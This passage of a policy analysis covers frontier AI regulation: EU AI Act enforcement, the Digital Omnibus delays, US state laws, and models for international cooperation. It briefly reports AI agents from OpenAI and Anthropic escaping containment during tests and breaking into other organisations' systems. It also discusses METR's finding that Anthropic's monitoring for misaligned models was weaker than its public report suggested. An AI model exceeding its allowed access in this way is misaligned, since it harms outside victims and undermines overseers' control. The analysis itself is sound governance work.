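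Most of what the AI Office knows therefore comes from the developers. Pour Demain, other organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell warn in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The Scientific Panel also told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews. The summer's incidents became public because the companies disclosed them. A developer that said nothing might have received no questions, which could discourage disclosure, so the Commission needs to inspect some companies that have reported no problems.

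### Would a developer rather leave Europe?

A developer can avoid the Act's duties for a model by not selling it in Europe. In the nearest recent case, Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to approved American organisations after the American export order ended. The restriction followed that order and worries about the model's abilities, so it doesn't show that Anthropic withheld the model because of European law. OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission's questions, and Stanciuc reports no threat by either to leave.

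The size of the fines helps to explain this. Suppose the developer with a turnover of $20 billion earns a fifth of that, $4 billion a year, in the EU. The maximum fine, $600 million, is less than two months of its EU revenue, so even one such fine would be a bad reason to leave the market. Selling a little less in the EU would barely reduce the maximum, because it depends on worldwide turnover.

The same figures suggest the deterrent could be weak. If compliance meant launching a model in Europe a month late, the developer would lose up to $333 million in revenue. The full fine is larger, but the developer would pay it only if the Commission caught the breach and imposed the maximum. Leaving aside damage to its reputation, the developer would do better to launch on time if it thought the chance of this was less than about 56 percent. It may not think a few dozen staff are that likely to detect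 the breach.

Withdrawal is a much bigger threat, but it would hurt Europe too. Europeans use American chatbots almost exclusively, so ordering a popular one off the market would disrupt millions of users and the businesses that depend on it. Blocking a new model is easier because no European uses it yet, so the Commission's power to stop a release is probably more credible than its power to recall a model. Developers have most to lose from a block when rivals are about to release something similar.

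The US government may also make enforcement more expensive. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a competition law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. He might find it harder to object to a case about the escaped agents, because on 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic its own demands for documents on safety incidents, according to Axios. Binding commitments would probably provoke Washington less than a fine, and could do more for safety if the Commission used them to require better containment of models during tests, which the Act may not let it order directly.

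## Has rivalry made frontier safety rules stronger or weaker?

Rivalry can strengthen or weaken frontier safety rules. Lawmakers who want to lead may build on one another's laws, and lawmakers who fear losing a technological race may delay or weaken their own. Both have happened since 2024, but much of the similar wording in frontier laws has little to do with rivalry. The EU was already facing American tariff threats when it amended the AI Act in 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI by a year or more but kept those for frontier models on schedule, although American companies make most of those models. The tariff threats may now make the EU slower to enforce the Act.

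### Laws that add to earlier laws

American states have done the most to raise requirements, by building on each other's laws. Illinois took California's text and added yearly audits. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. A legislature that acts second has a reason to go further, because its members get little credit for copying another state's law. Illinois also risked little, since it hosts no leading frontier developer that an audit rule could drive away.

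Developers can spread such additions beyond the state that made them. An auditor hired to comply with Illinois law will check the framework the company uses everywhere, so customers in Texas or France benefit too. But a company that wants one policy worldwide can either follow the strictest law everywhere or lobby for a single lenient law to replace the others.

Building on a shared text can also lower requirements. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. When Governor Hochul had legislators bring the bill closer to California's law, they dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

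The three states left out the strictest parts of the EU's Code, so lawmakers have not built on each other's expensive duties across the Atlantic. Lawmakers on both sides do want to lead, but they can do so by legislating first or by attracting imitators. Neither requires a strict law, and a strict law may even attract fewer imitators.

### Rules that governments put off

Fear of falling behind is harder to document, because governments rarely announce that they dropped a safety rule for this reason. Companies are sometimes more open about it. In its 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. California's law requires a developer to follow its own framework,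 so it also allows exceptions written into that framework, like this one.

Canada and Britain are the obvious candidates for governments where rivalry has weakened safety rules. Canada's bill lapsed for reasons unrelated to AI, but the government's focus on commercial use seems to explain why it hasn't revived the bill.

Britain's new Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. It still hasn't introduced a bill, although a parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, though he has also warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. The government could be taking the risk seriously but be unwilling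 to be strict alone, or it could want an excuse to wait.

The clearest loosening of safety rules came from the United States, even though it was ahead in AI. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his new term, and Vice President Vance's speech in Paris a few weeks later linked the lighter approach to the AI race. This suggests that a government may loosen its rules because it fears being overtaken, not only because it is behind.

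### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI is the best test of whether such fears weaken binding rules, because it amended a law already in force. (An omnibus is an EU law that changes several others at once.) The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Official Journal text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates adoption to 16 June for Parliament and 29 June for the Council, where national governments vote. A briefing by Parliament's research service instead gives 29 May 2026. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied.

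| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring software | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on "nudifier" apps and AI-made child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
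| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |

Some systems have even longer to comply. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can go on selling identical copies without meeting the rules until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to leave older products unchanged. Among these older systems, only those meant for public authorities have a fixed deadline, in August 2030.

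The EU also weakened some duties. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support staff in learning about it. The Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

For frontier developers, the Omnibus mostly added supervision. With some exceptions, the AI Office now has sole charge of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. For these systems, it may inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover. The European Union also told the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But the Commission lost the power to approve a code of practice by a formal act, which could have made it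 generally valid across the EU, so signing the Code will remain voluntary.

### Why the EU delayed the high-risk rules

Legislators gave missing standards as the main reason for the postponement, writing in the regulation's preamble that late standards and late national authorities would raise costs too much to justify the original date. This explanation fits their choice of which rules to postpone, since companies need standards to comply with the high-risk rules, while frontier developers can already use the Code. The postponement was also the least controversial part of the package. When talks between Parliament and the Council broke down after 12 hours in April 2026, the two sides had already agreed on it and were arguing about overlaps with other product laws, according to Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

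Missing standards explain the timing less well, because the standards bodies had already missed one deadline when the Commission refused a pause in July 2025. That month, the chief executives of 46 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). The Commission's spokesperson answered the next day that "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period" (IAPP, *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*). Four months later, the Commission proposed a pause.

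The standards bodies missed their extended deadline in the meantime, and the political argument changed too. The chief executives had presented the Act as a threat to "Europe's AI ambitions", according to SpaceDaily. In September Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank whose 2024 report set the EU's agenda on competitiveness, made a narrower case. His speech, published in Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), called the Act "another source of uncertainty" but granted that its first rules had caused no major complications and that the codes and guidelines had clarified companies' responsibilities. He objected to the coming high-risk stage. The Commission then proposed to delay that stage and left alone the model duties that the chief executives had also wanted to pause.

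Competitiveness also explains changes unrelated to standards, such as the lighter duties on staff training and the easier terms for medium-sized companies. The Commission could have responded to the missing standards by writing common specifications itself, as the Act allows, but it preferred more time.

### How much was American pressure?

The American government tried to influence the EU's AI Act. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act after pressure from big tech* (2025), reprinted from the Financial Times, quotes a senior EU official who said the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act. Officials worried that Trump might start a trade war or cut off intelligence and weapons for Ukraine. According to TechRepublic's *EU Considers Delaying Key AI Act Rules*, the Commission admitted to "constant contacts" with Washington but insisted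 that lawmaking "is not for a third country to decide".

In the trade framework published in August 2025, the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the EU promised to address American concerns about its deforestation law, its carbon border charge and two laws on corporate sustainability. The statement doesn't mention the AI Act. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for their traffic. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that digital laws had been "kept out of the trade talks", but Brussels Signal (2025) pointed out that the phrase about barriers let American officials raise the Act later.

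US officials and lawmakers have mostly pressed the EU on laws other than the AI Act. After the Commission proposed the Omnibus, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said it didn't go far enough. According to CEPA, he tied relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulate large online platforms. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted an investigation of the same two laws under Section 301, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. In August 2026, the US government was pressing the EU to ease its rules on companies' supply chains, according to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026).

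The Omnibus kept the EU's duties on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies, and strengthened the office that enforces them. If Washington had shaped the law, it should have won relief from those duties. Legislators also shortened a delay. According to the Irish Times, an early Commission draft would have postponed fines for breaking the transparency rules until August 2027. The final law gives extra time to mark output only to systems already on sale, and only until December 2026.

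This test isn't perfect, because American companies also sell many of the high-risk systems that got more time to comply. Nagrath points to Palantir, whose software police use in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, and to an industry report that found 65 percent of the main suppliers of AI to European health care are American. So Washington got some benefit from the postponement, even if the EU had other reasons for it. Still, missing standards explain which rules the EU postponed, and it changed its mind between July and November 2025 because of concerns about competitiveness. American pressure probably made the decision easier, but the final text would look much the same without it.

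Competitiveness is itself a form of rivalry, so the argument that rivalry weakens rules holds for high-risk AI. It holds less well for frontier models, partly because of the same motive. Only one European developer is above the EU's compute threshold, so strict rules for frontier models impose few direct costs on European industry. Mistral, the likely exception, asked for the pause and then signed the Code. A government that wants its own companies to catch up has good reason to keep rules that mostly bind their competitors. According to Uuk, the organisations that asked EU leaders in November 2026 to enforce the frontier rules in full argued that this would benefit European companies.

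Some critics think even the high-risk changes were slight. The law professor Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real" because they leave the requirements largely in place. Raposo wanted the EU to regulate less, so this judgement is stronger evidence that the EU cut little. But people unfairly rejected by hiring software in early 2027 will lack a protection they would have had under the old dates.

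### Other reasons why the texts look alike

Governments may end up with similar rules because they compete, listen to the same people, or react to the same events. Each explanation predicts different timing and wording for the laws.

| Explanation | Prediction | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Governments answer a rival's law with a stricter or looser one | Seen among American states; rare between the EU, the United States and China |
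| Company frameworks became law | Duties appear in company documents first, and laws ask little where companies promised little | Fits much of the content, but not audits, deadlines or fines |
| Seoul commitments of 2024 | Laws written after May 2024 repeat the promises | Fits companies better than laws |
| Shared experts | Similar ideas in different words, at about the same time | Fits the EU and California |
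| Shared incidents | New measures follow an event within months and address it | Fits 2026, but not the laws of 2025 |

Companies published safety frameworks before any government required them. Anthropic released one in September 2023, and the Oxford comparison found company precedents for most of the Code's safety measures. The American state laws also require the least where companies had promised the least, since none sets a level of danger that every developer must avoid. But legislators added deadlines for reporting incidents, penalties and whistleblower protection, which companies had little reason to impose on themselves. Companies have also borrowed from the rules, as when OpenAI took its definition of manipulation from the Code.

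The Seoul commitments came too late to be the source of the main legal duties. EU negotiators agreed on the Act's duties for the strongest models in December 2023, a California senator introduced SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols, in February 2024, and the Seoul summit took place that May. The signatories' most demanding promise was not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. The EU's Code has a similar rule, but the three state laws don't. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed the commitments, but China still doesn't require safety frameworks. The summit did get more companies to write frameworks, which gave legislators more material to work from.

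Some of the same experts worked on several of these projects. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code. Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2022 forecast about the Brussels effect, was a vice-chair, as were Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel. Bommasani and Reuel also worked on the expert report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, and SB 53 drew on that report. People who bring ideas from one project to another rarely bring the legal wording too, so the EU and California cover similar subjects in different words, while the three states share a text.

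Incidents explain the changes of 2026 better than rivalry does. Washington dropped its hands-off approach within two months of the Mythos announcement. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic questioned OpenAI and Anthropic within about three months of the July escapes, even though the two sides were at odds over European technology law throughout. A government that cared only about winning the race would have had little reason to slow its own leading companies, but Washington did so at some risk to its exports.

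Rivalry therefore explains little of the shared wording in frontier laws. It has had more influence on what they omit, because expensive duties are the ones a government would least like to impose alone.

### Do developers behave differently?

A law that enforces a company's own framework can't do much if the framework is weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 percent. The criteria are demanding, and some companies may do more than they write down. The scores date from before California's law took effect, so they are a useful baseline. If they haven't risen by 2027, publication and the threat of modest fines will have done little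 to improve the frameworks.

Companies have kept their voluntary promises better where outsiders can check them. They have done best on labelling AI-generated content, which anyone can look for, and worst on securing model weights, where outsiders can't see how good the protection is. The state laws only require companies to describe how they protect their weights.

The strongest evidence about one developer's actual safety comes from METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called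 the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters for the American laws because they allow redactions, which can leave the public more reassured than reviewers who see the withheld material. The EU's AI Office receives full reports, so it is better placed than the public if its staff can read them as critically as METR did.

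The escapes of July 2026 also suggest that written frameworks are not enough. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code and had frameworks under Californian law, yet their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The rules may have done more for disclosure. OpenAI sent the Commission a report that it may not have needed to send, as a company worried about its regulator would. It may also have done so because the victims would probably have gone public anyway.

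METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. If METR is right, company conduct has to improve quickly. Developers compete to make their models more capable, so each new release weakens that reason. A legal duty could offset this only if it made safeguards improve at least as fast as the models. The EU's evaluation standard at least rises as research advances, whereas the American states let each company set the pace.

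## Can rival regimes be made compatible without a single global law?

If safeguards have to improve as fast as the models do, regulators will need to know what has gone wrong at developers in other countries. Governments can share this information without all passing the same law. Their options for cooperation range from a common incident form, which requires little of them, to a common limit on what developers may build, which inspectors would have to check.

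| Tool | What each side must reveal | Why a government might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions and report formats | Nothing secret | Its own companies would have to change their paperwork |
| Exchange of incident reports | What companies told it in confidence | A rival could learn trade secrets, or use the report to fine the company |
| Joint testing | Test methods, and some access to models | Good tests for weapons knowledge are themselves dangerous |
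| Mutual recognition | How well its own regulator works | It gives up checking for itself |
| Agreed limits with verification | Where its large computing clusters are and what they run | Inspectors could spy, and a limit may freeze a rival's lead |

Some governments' AI safety institutes already test models together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has American, British and EU members but no Chinese one. In its first pilot, in November 2024, several institutes tested the same model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Until institutes agree on a method, a regulator can't tell whether two of them disagree about a model or only tested it differently. Test questions are harder to share than methods, because a good test for biological weapons is close to a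 list of what a weapon-maker needs to know. An institute could run its secret questions for a partner and report only the score, but the partner would have to trust the score.

A limit on training compute would be easier and less intrusive to verify than a limit on what a model can do. Suppose governments agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. On chips that perform 10^15 operations a second, that much training takes about 11.6 million chip-days, so finishing in six months would take about 64,000 chips running at full speed. Inspectors could find a data centre of that size from its electricity use and chip purchases, whereas checking a capability limit would require access to the model itself. But like any fixed compute threshold, the limit would allow more capable models as algorithms improved.

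The strictness game from earlier gives a rough idea of how good the checks must be. A state that secretly stops complying gains 1 in every round until the other notices, and loses 2 in every round after that. If the other notices with probability *p* in each round, the state does better to comply only if it values each round at more than 1/(1 + 2*p*) of the one before. That threshold is a third if detection is certain, as before, and two-thirds if the chance of detection is one in four. A government that expects AI to give somebody a decisive lead within a few years may care too little about later rounds for weak inspection to deter it from cheating.

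### What existing laws allow

The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed an arrangement to protect it. In the earlier example of the stolen weights, the Commission could use such an arrangement to pass the developer's report to an American agency. That would partly close the gap in the states' reporting rules without any state changing its law.

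Domestic laws can limit what information reaches foreign regulators. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but it does not list foreign regulators. China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in the country to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, so a Chinese developer would probably need permission to answer many of the EU AI Office's questions.

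SB 53 also has a narrow recognition clause. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standards, and it violates California law if it doesn't. The clause covers only incident reports, and foreign laws can't qualify. California could still make reporting easier for companies by designing its form to match the European one.

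Under the AI Act, foreign assessments have a different status for high-risk systems than for frontier models. If the EU has an agreement with another country, testing bodies there may certify high-risk systems for the European market. The Act has no such provision for frontier models. A developer that does not adhere to the Code of Practice may prove compliance by other adequate means, and a foreign institute's test report could be part of its evidence, but the Commission decides how much weight to give it.

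Recognition also works only where two rules require the same thing. The EU could accept an Illinois audit as evidence that a company follows its own framework, but it would still need the Code's tests of the model itself.

### Aviation: relying on another regulator's approval

Aviation has the best-developed system of mutual recognition. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries must accept each other's airworthiness certificates if the rules behind them meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. These certificates cover individual aircraft, while a new design needs a type certificate from the regulator in the manufacturer's country, which other regulators then "validate". When the European regulator, EASA, has certified a new Airbus, the American FAA concentrates on novel features and differences between the two sets of rules, and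 relies on EASA for much of the rest. An EU-US agreement, in force since 2011, sets how far each side may rely on the other.

Regulators inspect one another to check that this trust is still justified. ICAO audits national aviation authorities, and the FAA can stop a country's airlines from adding flights to the United States if their home authority does not meet ICAO standards.

The system failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA, which had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff and had not done a complete review of the flight-control software behind the crashes. China's regulator grounded the plane the day after the second crash, EASA followed a day later, and the FAA a day after that. EASA then insisted on its own review and let the plane fly again about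 ten weeks after the FAA did. Nine foreign authorities, including China's, also joined a review of how the FAA had certified the plane, which suggests that rivals can examine each other's regulators when the danger is obvious enough.

An AI version of mutual recognition would need the same safeguard: each regulator's right to examine a model itself and withdraw recognition quickly. It would also need an official approval to recognise, but American law has no type certificate for a model, and the state statutes leave most of the judgement to the developer, as the FAA left it to Boeing. Engineers understand how aircraft fail far better than anyone understands how frontier models fail, and a developer may change a model many times a year.

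Aviation's system for investigating accidents may be easier to borrow. The country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, the countries that designed and built the plane have a right to take part, and ICAO's rules make prevention the only purpose. Keeping blame out of the investigation encourages people to speak. By contrast, the EU's AI Office receives AI incident reports and can also fine the companies that send them.

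### Basel: one minimum, many versions

Bank regulators tried setting a common minimum standard. In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from rich countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital here means mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors do. Each member writes the accord, which is not a treaty, into its own law.

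It began as a conflict over strictness, much like the one over frontier AI. American banks complained that higher capital requirements at home would lose them business to Japanese banks, which held less. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a joint rule. Foreign banks wanted to operate in New York and London, and the prospect of having to meet the Anglo-American rule there helped persuade Japan and the others to agree.

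The Committee found it harder to make the minimum equally strict everywhere. Later versions of the rules let large banks estimate risk with their own models. In 2013 the Committee had banks assess identical hypothetical loans, and their estimates differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios by up to two percentage points from a benchmark of 10 percent. In 2014 reviewers from other member countries judged the EU's version of the rules "materially non-compliant", but no penalty followed. The European Commission has since delayed the rules on trading risk twice, until January 2027, because the United States had not adopted its version and European banks feared a disadvantage.

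Safety frameworks resemble the banks' models, since each developer writes its own thresholds and decides when an AI model has reached them. Regulators could copy the Committee's exercise cheaply by giving a dozen developers the same open-weight model, asking each to rate it under its own framework, and publishing the spread of ratings. Developers with something to hide might decline, but the AI Office could require those that sell in Europe to take part, or at least make refusal awkward.

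### What governments proposed in 2026

Support for the demanding tools came partly from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies asked for an international framework that could slow frontier development (Hsiao 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). Governments made at least five proposals in the following months.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who is missing |
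|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Testing before release, shared incident reports, perhaps a new institution | United States, China, Britain, France |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Common evaluation framework, aligned incident classes, alert systems | United States, China |
| UN framework, requested 23 November | Safety measures, a testing regime, basic oversight | Open to all; Washington rejects global rules |
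| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Human control, disclosure, independent checks, beneficial use | Nobody has signed yet |
| Technology Stability Board | A standing safety body, details open | Nobody has joined yet |

The September call, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), goes furthest. It lists leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission, who want mandatory testing before release. They also ask UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds. President Trump rejected global AI rules at the UN that same week, according to Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026). Also in September, he had top executives sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of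 AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation.

The Paris Call has more detail on the lighter tools. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google, Meta or xAI. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, keep them in a shared public repository and align how they classify incidents. Developers promise ways to shut a model down even during training and internal use, a stage where the EU's authority is disputed. The declaration also refers to safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", which could allow for mutual recognition. It has no deadlines and promises outside evaluation only "where appropriate". Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that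 the French group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

Even the published versions of the Paris call differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. Canada was still updating its page, so the omission may be an oversight, but verification is the item that would burden signatories most.

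Californian law could make some of these promises legally binding. If a developer writes its Paris commitment on shutdowns into its safety framework, SB 53 requires the developer to comply with it, even though the US government never signed. The company's lawyers may therefore prefer to leave the commitment out of the framework.

In Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wanted openness about near misses as well as serious incidents (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)), and suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council how two new UN bodies could help. The Global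 Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a say, and a scientific panel gives them all the same evidence (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The United States voted against the panel's membership when the General Assembly approved it in February. The Barbados summit's call to action was about investment in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed shared regional pools of computing power. Many governments may want something like that in return for supporting strict rules on models they don't build.

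Britain is seeking an AI compact through the G20, where the United States, China and the EU all have seats. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute had just warned Prime Minister Burnham that companies now use AI to build their next models, according to a letter quoted in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the plan needs both the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either can block or weaken the compact. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, also points to tight deadlines and internal disagreements.

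According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, the EU is renewing its push through the G7, the G20 and the UN because it believes that Trump, weakened by the US midterm elections, will be easier to persuade. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, sees an opening in Congress but expects it to take time. Congress can regulate American developers, but the president conducts diplomacy, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

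Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board has the least public detail, though the open letter to EU leaders supports it. Its name echoes the Financial Stability Board, which has no legal powers but coordinates financial regulators and reviews how its members carry out agreed reforms. Prime Minister Mark Carney chaired that board from 2011 to 2018. AI minister Evan Solomon has discussed a new organisation with counterparts abroad (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026), and on 3 December he called the need urgent (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). If the new board follows the Financial Stability Board's model, then like Basel it will probably have the strength of regular peer review but be unable to make anyone comply.

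### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have talked about AI risk without agreeing on any rule for developers. Their officials discussed it in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required no inspections and cost companies nothing. AI regulation was ruled out at a meeting between the two countries, according to an October 2026 headline from the Brazilian Senate's news service.

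Others have tried to bring China in. Carney met Xi on 17 November and proposed shared monitoring methods and lessons from incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). The Canadian account of the meeting mentions stronger cooperation but no mechanism or timetable.

An early-warning agreement may be the most realistic start. States adopted a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined. A government that warns its rival about an escaped AI agent or stolen model weights gives away much less than one that admits inspectors. Both sides gain, because neither can keep an escaped agent out of its own networks by law. However, the government giving the warning would have to admit an embarrassing failure, and its rival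 might exploit the news before the developer had fixed the problem.

### Do competing forums help?

Having several forums gives governments more places to start. American companies could sign the Paris Call although their government would not. Kazakhstan backed the September call and also signed up to China's World AI Cooperation Organization, so governments don't have to choose between the strict text and the lenient one. But they can cite the lenient one as proof that they are already acting. Britain's preference for agreeing international principles before passing a domestic bill carries a similar risk, because British law could end up waiting for the slowest G20 member.

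So far the new forums have added few new governments. Five of the nine that signed the Paris Call had already backed the September call, and the two lists together cover only 24 countries. Few of these countries have a frontier developer. That matters little for incident forms, but a limit on models would have little effect without the United States and China. Basel began with two governments whose markets the others needed, and more governments joined later. American and Chinese officials could likewise agree on a limit first, either in one of these forums or outside them.

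For report formats, though, competing forums do harm. The Paris signatories, the September group and the UN all want shared incident reporting, and Britain is drafting its own standards. A developer that had to fill in a different form for each would be worse off than it is now. Britain's institute could avoid this by basing its proposal for Miami on the European template, but Britain would then have to let the EU take the credit.
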